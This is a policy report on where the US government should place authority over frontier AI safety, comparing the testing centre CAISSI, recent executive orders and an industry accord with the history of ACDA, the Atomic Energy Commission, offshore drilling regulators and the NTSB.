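# Where to place government authority over frontier AI safety: lessons from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

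## The choice to be made and the bodies that exist now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased models. A government that wants to oversee frontier AI has to decide who responds when a company reports that a model it wants to release can, for example, break into protected computer networks or help an amateur develop a biological weapon. Whoever is responsible must find out whether the report is right, judge how serious the danger is, and act on that judgement, which may mean delaying the release. Lawmakers could give these jobs to a new agency outside every department, a unit inside an existing department, an office close to the president, or an industry body under government supervision.

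### Who would handle the case in the United States today

As of December 2026 the answer depends on the kind of danger, and hacking ability has its own procedure. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), directs the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security to build a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of War's code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A company can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model even to selected outside partners. All of this is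 voluntary, and Trump specified that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Much of the procedure is not public. Officials finished the framework for the voluntary reviews by their deadline of 1 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the document. In September a coalition was still asking for it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that members of Congress need full access to the administration's scheme while they work on their own law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so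 nobody outside can catch a mistake.

The order's tests cover only cyber abilities. For a warning about biological or chemical weapons, the company would naturally first call the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) CAISSI runs unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks on models that companies agree to show it.

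Another body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its job is to implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September.

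*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks the monitoring again, and a committee of independent board members receives all their reports and makes sure that someone fixes any problems. The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising industry self-regulation.

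In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the Force to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the accord, the people who would discover the dangerous ability, judge it and act on it all work for the company, sit on its board or have a contract with it.

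None of these arrangements lets an official order a company to hold a model back. The government did restrain frontier models in 2026, though, using a law made for another purpose. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Commerce formally took the decision on Mythos and Fable, but that it came out of a contest among people with influence over the president, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. The department's own testing centre seems to have examined the model days before it went offline, but the tests seem to have made little difference.

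If a company made the report tomorrow, the NSA or CAISSI would probably establish the facts. Who would judge them is much harder to predict. The Force may have brought some order to the contest that Transformer described in the summer, but its published work so far concerns the companies' own controls, and no public document gives it the final decision on a particular model.

### Terms for the rest of the discussion

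Authority here means the legal power to demand information, set rules, and delay or forbid actions. The Commerce Department used it to put export controls on Mythos and Fable. A test report from CAISSI is only advice, however alarming its findings are.

A standalone agency is a body outside every department, with its own head, budget and staff. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which existed from 1961 to 1999, was one. An embedded unit is an office inside a host department, and its head answers to that department's chief. CAISSI is an embedded unit in the Commerce Department. Press usage is looser. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, calls CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", although the head of its parent institute is also its acting director.

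A body's formal independence depends on who has the legal power to fund it and to appoint, dismiss and instruct its head. It has practical influence if its work leads decision-makers to choose differently than they otherwise would have.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a government body can have influence without direct regulatory powers. It tests frontier models from inside a government department and, like CAISSI, has no such powers, yet Transformer judged it the more influential of the two within its own government. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and regulators and the national cyber security agency use its findings. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre. However, these documents include only what the companies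 chose to publish, and the American centre may have reported problems privately. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs from both bodies because it helps to enforce a statute, the AI Act, under which the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers.

### The American testing centre and its three names

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The reference entry *US AISI* dates its founding to 2023, under President Biden, and its first renaming to June 2025. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its head is therefore two steps below the Secretary of Commerce.

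When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in 2025, it also gave a new account of the institute's purpose. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropped "safety" and added "innovation". The third name followed in autumn 2026, after Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". He signed it on the same day as the accord.

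The new name did not bring new work. The list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one Lutnick issued for CAISI, with "SI" for "AI". Under it the centre is to:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security;
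- assess the abilities of American and rival systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour in rivals' systems;
- work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods of evaluation;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The first five tasks are broadly what one would expect of a technical testing body. The sixth is advocacy on behalf of the companies whose models the centre tests, and the same page introduces the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. A body has a mission conflict when it must pursue two aims that pull against each other, such as promotion and safety. It is hard to tell from a list of tasks how much this conflict matters in practice. An evaluator can test a model honestly and also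 argue against a foreign regulation, but the two tasks would conflict if the test result were the best argument for that regulation.

CAISSI has no power to compel anyone, so it can test an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to such testing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), and the centre coordinates it. Nothing obliges a company to change a model because of what the testers find. As Transformer observed, no law obliges the rest of the government to listen to the centre either. Congress has not written the centre's responsibilities into statute, which is why Lutnick could give it a new name and purpose by announcement. Under Executive Order 14409, even its parent institute, NIST, has only a consulting role. The Treasury, War and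 Homeland Security departments design the classified tests and consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director.

The centre still operates, on about $10 million a year, despite a director dismissed within days and a halt to publishing its assessments of particular models. In November 2026 it released for public comment NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. For the company in the opening example, the measurement that matters is whether an amateur with the model gets closer to a weapon than an amateur with a search engine. NIST has also listed new CAISSI guidance on preparing for incidents while developers train and evaluate models, and an earlier joint exercise with Britain's AISI. The United States therefore has a body that can work out how to find the danger,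 but it has not decided what should happen when that body finds one.

### Why an arms control agency is a useful comparison

The United States has faced a similar choice about where to place authority before. In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) as a standalone agency, replacing a year-old disarmament office inside the State Department. In 1973, after the first agreements with the Soviet Union to limit strategic weapons, the Nixon administration cut the agency back, and it had no confirmed director from January to July. On 1 April 1999 the government abolished ACDA and moved its functions and staff into the State Department, a step called absorption in this report. In 2005 the department merged bureaus that had inherited the work, and in 2025 it again reorganised what remained.

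ACDA was a small technical body whose job was to argue for restraint among much larger departments with other aims. The Defense Department wanted capable weapons, and the State Department wanted good relations with allies and adversaries. ACDA's staff had to know enough about missiles and verification to make a useful contribution, and they had to get others in government to listen. A frontier AI body would be in much the same position among departments that want economic growth, military advantage or good relations with AI companies. ACDA's history is also long enough to be informative. It served under eight presidents, some of whom wanted arms control and some of whom distrusted it, and the same line of work moved from an embedded unit to a standalone agency and back again. The obvious weakness of the comparison is that governments owned the weapons ACDA dealt with, whereas private companies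 build frontier AI.

### Four tests for any proposed home

Proposals for a frontier AI body range from giving CAISI more money in its current place in government to creating a new regulator. Four useful tests for comparing them are expertise, independence, access and risk of capture.

Expertise means the body can hire and keep people who understand frontier models well enough to test them and to notice when a company's own tests are poor. CAISI has more expertise than its size would suggest. Transformer reported that it is widely seen as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

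A body is independent to the extent that it can reach and report an unwelcome finding without losing its director, its budget or its right to publish. Elected leaders have a legitimate claim to political control, meaning direction through appointments, dismissals, budgets and orders, and a body wholly free of that control would be accountable to nobody.

Access has two parts. Access to information is the ability to examine models, company records and secret intelligence. Access to decisions is the right and the practical ability to present views to decision-makers, including the president. The Mythos episode suggests that CAISI had some access to information but little access to decisions.

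Greater access can reduce a body's independence. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in the ABC News report, that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money, and both groups could be right.

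Industry capture is the steady shift of a public body's decisions in favour of the firms it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because a body that depends on companies for models, information and future recruits has reasons to stay on good terms with them. The risk is plainest where the industry supervises itself. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may permit the leading companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation, through which they would write their own safety and security standards. Such a body would probably have the best engineers and the fullest view of the models, but it might not be willing to tell one of its own members to stop.

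## Deciding which functions belong together

Authority over AI safety covers at least six functions: researching and testing models, writing standards, licensing or blocking releases, investigating incidents, responding to emergencies, and negotiating with other states. One body could do them all, but lawmakers need to decide which functions belong together before they choose a department, because a department that suits one function can be a bad place for another.

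### What each function needs

Research and testing need secrecy. A report on an unreleased model contains trade secrets and, if the model is dangerous, may show a reader how to misuse it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn that any body with early access to every leading company's models would become a prime target for spies. Testers also need companies to be frank with them, at least while no law forces companies to open their models. Testing therefore fits poorly with licensing, because a company that knows its tester can block a release has a reason to show the tester as little as possible.

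Writing standards takes neutrality and time. Most of the work can and should happen in public, because companies need to read a standard to follow it. A body that both writes a standard and judges models against it will be slow to notice that the standard is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists makes the same complaint about the NSA director's double role.

Licensing needs legal force, a procedure that will survive a lawsuit, and reasonable speed, since delay costs the company money. It conflicts most with incident investigation. If a model causes harm after officials have approved it, someone other than those officials has to determine whether the approval was a mistake. Investigators need the power to demand records and, above all, neutrality.

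Emergency response needs people who can give orders within hours and already have the relevant intelligence. It fits badly with standards work, which depends on slow consultation, and in a small body every emergency takes testers away from their work. Negotiators must keep their positions secret, and they need testers to tell them what could be verified under an agreement. But negotiators may be tempted to play down a finding that embarrasses a foreign partner. The State Department knew this problem well from arms control.

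Some of these are only differences in working habits, which a competent manager can handle with separate offices and separate secrecy rules. A mission conflict is harder to manage because success at one aim counts as failure at the other. A licensing office that also had to increase exports of American AI would face that problem in every close case.

### Why agencies neglect what nobody can measure

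The legal scholar Eric Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, explains how a mission conflict can distort an agency's work even when everyone in it is honest. He applies the economics of delegation to Congress, which gives an agency several goals and then rewards or punishes it through budgets, hearings and the scope of its powers. Economists have found that an agent does well when its tasks are complements, so that work on one makes the others easier, and badly when they are substitutes, so that work on one gets in the way of the others. They have also found that an agent whose rewards depend on results puts its effort into the tasks where results are easy to measure. Biber therefore predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easy to measure.

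The prediction only requires that Congress be unsure how hard the agency is trying, and so judge the agency by what Congress can count. It holds even if the agency is neither lazy nor captured by industry and agrees with Congress about what matters.

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. In 1960 Congress told it to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, water and wildlife as well as timber, but timber kept its priority for many years. Timber sales are easier to count than endangered species, many of which are rare and secretive. The service also recruited and trained people who saw timber production as the core of the job, so it was slow to develop better measures of its other goals. Biber acknowledges that the service may instead have been doing what Congress really wanted, since Congress kept asking for higher timber sales.

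This could apply to AI. A body responsible for both growth and safety could count the models it approved, the days it spent on each one and the investment that followed, but not the attacks it prevented. Frontier AI testing also lacks a settled science of measurement. Nguyen and colleagues write that tests of frontier models carry unreported uncertainty, and that a model's certificate goes out of date when the model changes.

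Biber thinks splitting an agency makes sense when a neglected goal needs a staff who care about it, but he considers this remedy's use quite limited because many goals are too entangled to separate. It would be "just plain silly", he writes, to have different agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. They would need constant coordination, perhaps through yet another agency, which would then have all the same conflicting goals.

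He therefore also considers ways for one agency to check another. The second agency can have a right to comment, which works only if somebody listens, or a stronger power, a veto. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to ensure that their projects do not drive a species to extinction, and private citizens can sue to enforce the requirement. A veto secures a minimum level of compliance more reliably, but it leads to more litigation or takes more of the president's time. A tester of AI models could have either power over a release decision made elsewhere, so lawmakers can give safety separate representation without moving every function into a separate agency.

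### What the performance data show

In *Structured to Fail?* (2012), the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan tested whether regulators with several purposes perform worse. Between 2002 and 2008, President George W. Bush's budget office rated almost every federal programme on a common scale. Carrigan used the part of each rating that measured results, averaging the scores of 1,062 programmes by agency for 144 agencies.

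The 38 agencies that mixed regulation with some other job averaged 47.9 points out of 100, while the other 106 averaged 56.9. The gap was about 9.5 points, or roughly a fifth of the mixed regulators' average score, after Carrigan controlled for funding and for either the agency's political leaning or its parent department. Most other combinations of functions showed no significant penalty, so simply having a lot to do does not seem to explain the gap.

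The data fit less well with the usual explanation, that an agency's other work crowds out regulation. Within mixed agencies, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and other programmes scored 48.2, nearly the same. Carrigan also used a staff survey to check whether confusion about goals explained mixed agencies' lower scores. About 29 per cent of employees at mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 per cent elsewhere. Confusion about goals accounted for part of the poor performance, but mixing functions still predicted lower scores after he controlled for it.

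These results do not refute Biber, because the ratings measured progress towards stated goals, and the neglect Biber worries about is worst where progress is hard to state or measure. Agencies with more conservative reputations also scored higher. A difference in reputation like that between Labor and Interior corresponded to about 11 points. Carrigan controlled for this, but it is a reason not to treat the scores as a precise measure of quality.

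Comparing agencies cannot show what would happen if Congress divided one of them. Carrigan suspects that some regulators with mixed functions score badly because their work is inherently complicated, and that this complexity is also why their functions were combined. His central distinction is between goals, which can conflict, and the daily tasks that serve them, which may still depend on each other. Critics of the US Federal Reserve, for example, said that setting monetary policy distracted it from supervising banks, while its chairmen replied that supervision gave it information it needed for monetary policy.

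Carrigan modeled this mathematically, with outside events making each goal easier or harder to reach. When events push both goals in the same direction, it matters less whether one agency or two pursue them. When events affect the goals independently, a combined agency has the most to gain from shifting resources between them, but confusion about priorities also becomes harmful. When events help one goal and hurt the other, confusion does even more harm and coordination helps less, so the case for separation is strongest. A sudden jump in a model's hacking ability looks like this last situation, because it can make the model more valuable to its developer and more dangerous to everyone else.

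### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics complained through the 1960s and early 1970s that the AEC's safety rules were too weak, and in 1974 Congress split the agency. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

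The division gave the country a regulator that no longer had to promote the technology it regulated, and it has lasted for half a century because Congress wrote it into law. But it did not produce a good regulator straight away. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, whose staff had largely come from the AEC. The commission also criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing plants at the expense of wider safety problems. Biber's theory would predict something close to this even for an agency with only a safety mission, since licences are easier to count than avoided accidents.

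The split also made coordination harder. The national laboratories went to the agency responsible for research and promotion, so the NRC had to set up its own research office and buy much of its technical work from those laboratories. An AI regulator that had to borrow its testers from the Commerce Department would be in a similar position.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and released millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Within about a month Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the agency. By October 2011 the department had divided the agency's work among a revenue office, a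 leasing bureau and a safety bureau, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

A national commission blamed the combination of leasing and safety for "a confusion of goals" that left MMS open to outside pressure (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission also thought MMS lacked money, technical expertise and adequate rules, which reorganising the agency would not provide.

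Carrigan argues that revenue collection probably had little to do with weak safety oversight at MMS, because the agency had kept its revenue staff in a separate division from the start. Leasing and safety did sit close together, which made it possible for one to dominate the other. But Interior had joined them in 1982 because two older agencies had failed to coordinate them. Carrigan attributes the later tilt towards drilling mainly to Congress, successive presidents and public opinion, all of which favoured more production from the mid-1990s, and a separate safety bureau would have faced the same politicians.

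The clearest gain from the break-up was regular access for safety officials to Interior's political leaders. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson that a separate bureau automatically put a safety official in those leaders' regular meetings with bureau heads. Before that, safety had mostly come up after an incident.

The quality of the work improved much more slowly. In *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that BSEE still investigated incidents under policies that predated the disaster. In 2017 GAO added the restructuring to its list of high-risk government activities. A later edition of the list credited the bureau with meeting all the criteria for the restructuring, after a programme of more than 180 actions, according to 10/12 Industry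 Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. Even so, GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* reports that the bureau rarely fined companies for missing deadlines to dismantle old wells and platforms.

In July 2026 the Department of the Interior reunited its leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Its *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* cites better coordination and less duplication as reasons, since the old arrangement divided planning, permitting, inspection and enforcement between two bureaus. Those problems are plausible, but it will be hard to tell whether the merger itself helps or harms safety, because staffing is changing too. The two bureaus' combined staff had already fallen from 1,500 to about 1,000, and the administration wants to cut it to 874. Cruickshank thinks safety can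 keep its prominence in the merged agency if its leaders want it to.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's review of Carrigan's later book on the subject describes a costly cycle in which governments combine agencies to improve coordination, break them up after one goal suffers, and then combine them again. Offshore drilling regulation has now been through the whole cycle. The two reforms also differed in durability because Salazar separated leasing from safety by a secretary's order, which another secretary could reverse the same way. *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, ENR's account of the national commission's report, shows that the commission had wanted a new safety agency completely separate from the leasing division.

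### A separate investigator

Aviation has a narrower separation, between regulating and investigating accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American aircraft and certifies new designs, and by law it also encourages the development of aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Congress first placed the board inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, but in 1974 it passed a law making the board fully independent, reasoning that an investigator may have to criticise the department's rules and decisions.

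The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and issues recommendations, but it cannot change a rule or ground an aircraft. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical staff to help establish the facts, but the board's own staff do the analysis and reach the conclusion. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies somewhat less reason to treat an investigation as the first stage of a trial.

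This arrangement proved useful after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. The NTSB took part in the foreign-led investigations. In September 2019, it criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, which the FAA had accepted when it certified the aircraft. An investigator inside the FAA would have had to criticise their own employer. The weakness is that the FAA can decline the board's recommendations, so the board depends on publicity and its reputation for accuracy.

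Of the six AI functions, investigating incidents is probably the easiest to separate. An investigator needs technical help from testers and companies but does not need to coordinate with the licensing office every day. Separating leasing from offshore safety was harder because both bureaus dealt with the same drilling plans.

### Does the AI testing centre belong in Commerce?

By July 2026 some members of Congress had discussed moving the testing centre, then still called CAISI, out of the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that they see a possible conflict between the department's main mission, economic growth, and the centre's concern with safety. Japan had a similar arrangement before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when its nuclear safety agency sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Carrigan recounts that critics argued this had weakened the agency's oversight,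 and the government moved the work to the environment ministry.

A defender of the present arrangement can reply that the centre needs the companies' cooperation. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies currently grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They may show more to a department they regard as friendly than to one they regard as a policeman. In Carrigan's terms, growth and safety may conflict as goals, but the tasks behind them may still benefit from being in one place because they all involve close contact with the same few companies. This argument would be much weaker if Congress gave testers a legal right of access.

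The events of 2026 do not strongly support the charge against Commerce in particular. The White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days. Commerce, though devoted to growth, at least formally blocked two leading American products, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the pressure to restore access came from Bessent at the Treasury and Wiles at the White House. As with MMS, much of the pressure came from above, and moving the centre to another department would not have prevented it.

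The mission conflict would worsen if Commerce gave the centre the power to license models. At present the centre can report a danger without deciding whether the danger outweighs the commercial benefits. Biber's theory suggests that if the centre made that decision inside a department that Congress judges by economic results, it would usually give the benefits too much weight. It therefore seems better to keep research and testing together and to give the power to block a release to someone else, who would have to respond to the testers' findings in writing.

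### Separating specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues propose a different division of the work in response to a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision. Companies would submit models to the new body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deployment in the United States.

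The CFR essay would split such a body's work into three parts, with separate structures and budgets:

- Specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would run only on money from outside the AI industry.
- Infrastructure, meaning shared testing tools, would run on industry money, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that builds AI benchmarks.
- Evaluation would go to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. The essay suggests pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

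Multiyear agreements would guarantee both the companies' funding and access to their models, including models they use only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

The proposal does more to address the coordination problem than a simple break-up would. If all evaluators use the same tools, their results should be comparable even though they work for different institutions. Strictly separating specifications from evaluation could still do harm at this stage. As the essay acknowledges, nobody has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, so the people who define an adequate test will learn much of what they need from the people running tests. Separate budgets with close contact between the staffs would preserve that learning and most of the protection against industry influence.

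The three parts also cover only testing and standards. The essay's design does not settle who could stop a release, who would take charge in an emergency or who would investigate if a certified model caused a disaster. Neither the evaluators who passed the model nor the body that wrote the specification they used should run that investigation.

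## Writing the founding law: how ACDA was set up in 1961

ACDA was the US government's third attempt in six years to find the right place for arms control work. President Eisenhower had put the work first in the White House and then in the State Department, so the people who drafted the 1961 law had recently seen both arrangements up close.

### A disarmament adviser in the White House

In 1955 Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen, a former governor, as his special assistant for disarmament. Eisenhower's announcement, archived by The American Presidency Project, gave the post cabinet rank. Stassen was to develop policy for both the president and the State Department, but his conclusions would take effect only if the National Security Council (NSC) concurred and the president approved. The NSC includes the heads of the foreign policy and defence departments, so Stassen needed the agreement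 of the same people whose views he was supposed to supplement.

Stassen got on worst with Secretary of State John Foster Dulles. Time reported that Stassen had promised the Western allies that he would consult them before making specific proposals to the Soviet Union, but had then started private talks with the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin. The allies complained, and Dulles called Stassen in. In his September 1957 *Letter From the Secretary of State to the President*, Dulles warned Eisenhower that such talks would "dangerously breach our relations with our Western Allies" and might still produce no agreement worth having. He added that Stassen accepted that their views were "perhaps irreconcilable".

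Stassen then asked the NSC to let the United States accept an end to nuclear testing without insisting on a simultaneous end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. According to Time's *Behind the Scenes*, Dulles stood aside while the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the plan, with support from the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Eisenhower soon decided to let Stassen go. Time noted that Stassen had also caused a row in 1956 over Richard Nixon's renomination as vice president.

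Stassen had access to decisions, so losing an argument in front of the president does not show that his office was in the wrong place. The post was weak because it depended on Eisenhower's confidence in Stassen personally. The Dwight D. Eisenhower Library's records for Stassen's office run only from 1955 to 1958.

### An office inside the State Department

In late 1959 Eisenhower asked for a new study of how to organise arms control work. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, proposed an arms control office in the Executive Office of the President, with the State Department keeping sole responsibility for negotiations. Christian Herter, who had succeeded Dulles, wanted the whole effort in his department. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Herter won Eisenhower over with the Defense Department's support. State and Defense, the two departments that arms control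 was most likely to inconvenience, therefore helped decide where in government to put it.

The US Disarmament Administration opened in September 1960 with perhaps 40 or 50 people. *Memorandum From Dillon to Eisenhower* described a unit that would report directly to Herter "with relative autonomy" and mentioned a search for an outstanding public figure to lead it, but it opened under a temporary head, the career diplomat Edmund Gullion.

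One of them was Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist who thought disarmament had no prospects and did not want the job. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), he recalled his superiors telling him, more or less, that if he did not go there he might not be going anywhere. He also remembered the unit as a response to election-year criticism that the government was doing too little for peace. A separate agency would have needed a law, which Congress would not have passed in time. James Goodby, who joined ACDA's staff in 1961, gives the same political explanation in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, where he calls the unit "effectively a bureau of the State Department".

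After taking office in 1961, President Kennedy asked John McCloy, a Republican who had been the American high commissioner in occupied Germany, to study the problem for five months. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1961), Kennedy reported the study's conclusion that the country needed a considerably larger effort "in terms of size, range of skills and authority". In *Creation of U.S. Agency for Arms Control and Disarmament* (1961), Muskie told fellow senators that agencies had sometimes disagreed about policy, and that the United States had often looked indecisive in negotiations because nobody coordinated them.

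Most of that disorder predated the Disarmament Administration, which was less than ten months old when Kennedy sent his bill to Congress. McCloy and Kennedy judged the unit too small and too junior, but it hadn't existed long enough for anyone to learn whether a well-staffed unit inside the State Department could have worked.

### Why supporters wanted a separate agency

Graham (2008), in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, gave a Senate subcommittee the fullest version of the argument. The State Department's main task is to maintain good relations with other countries. Arms control often harms those relations, because it can mean pressing Pakistan about nuclear weapons or accusing Russia of breaking a treaty. The regional bureau for that country will then object. The department will usually put better relations in the short term ahead of arms control, so arms control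 needs an advocate who can bypass the department and go directly to the president.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The claim that arms control usually loses inside State depends on evidence, and Thomas Graham, who had a long career at ACDA, is not a neutral witness. Dulles's letter does support him, since Dulles put the feelings of the allies ahead of an agreement with Moscow. Dulles may well have been right, but the argument still holds if the president should make such a choice after hearing both sides, and a department with a stake in the answer should not settle it beforehand.

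The bill's two best-known witnesses both spoke along these lines. By Graham's account, McCloy testified in effect that the subject was too important to be "buried in the State Department". Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, said disarmament involved "a wealth of technical, scientific, and military problems", many of them outside his department's formal concerns. Department heads rarely testify that a job is too big for their department, and Rusk's support must have helped. He gave up little control, however, because the bill left the new director partly under his direction.

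### The case against, and how Kennedy answered it

Some opponents objected to arms control itself. Krepon's *ACDA* describes critics who believed that every limited step led inevitably to disarmament and that agreements with a sworn enemy were a trap. An agency with its own budget and staff would keep producing such steps.

Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense, worried about who would work at ACDA. He told Congress that the agency might become "a Mecca for a wide variety of screwballs" and then "a sort of bureau of beatniks". His concern about recruitment was reasonable, because a body with a single cause attracts people who already believe in it, and other departments then discount whatever it tells them.

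A third objection was that a country should have one foreign policy. Stassen's private talks had shown the risk of a second official speaking for the United States, and many senators wanted the Secretary of State firmly in charge. Goodby later noticed another drawback of separation, which was that most of the people in the State Department who favoured a ban on nuclear tests left when the staff of the Disarmament Administration moved to ACDA.

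Kennedy answered the sceptics largely through appointments. He chose William Foster, a Republican industrialist and former Deputy Secretary of Defense, as the first director. In his *Remarks in New York City Upon Signing Bill*, Kennedy gave Foster the rank of an under secretary of state. McCloy became chairman of the agency's advisory committee, and Lovett himself joined it. Sonnenfeldt thought the appointments told Republicans that two tough men were running arms control. The appointments seem to have worked, but only for a time, because no law can guarantee that the next director will reassure the same people.

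### Getting the bill through Congress

FAS (1961), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, credits McCloy's small staff with the bill's passage. Kennedy helped little at first, apart from telling Democratic leaders in midsummer that he had to have the bill. McCloy and four aides spoke to every member of Congress who mattered and returned with answers to their objections. McCloy also argued for the bill before the Senate Republicans' policy committee, which the newsletter called an extraordinary step.

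The closest recorded vote came on 8 September 1961, on Senator Barry Goldwater's proposal to remove the agency's power to conduct, support or coordinate studies of disarmament. Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 177* gives the result as 43 in favour and 46 against, so two senators changing sides would have carried it. Without research, the director would have had to rely on the Pentagon's own figures when arguing with it. The Senate passed the bill the same day by 73 votes to 14, so many of the senators who wanted to remove the agency's research power still voted to create the agency.

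The House passed its own version on 19 September by 290 to 54. The two bills placed the agency differently:

- The Senate bill put it under an under secretary of state, whom the Secretary of State would supervise and direct. In the terms used here, that is an embedded unit.
- The House bill gave the director "independent status in important respects" and a "special and close relationship" with the Secretary.

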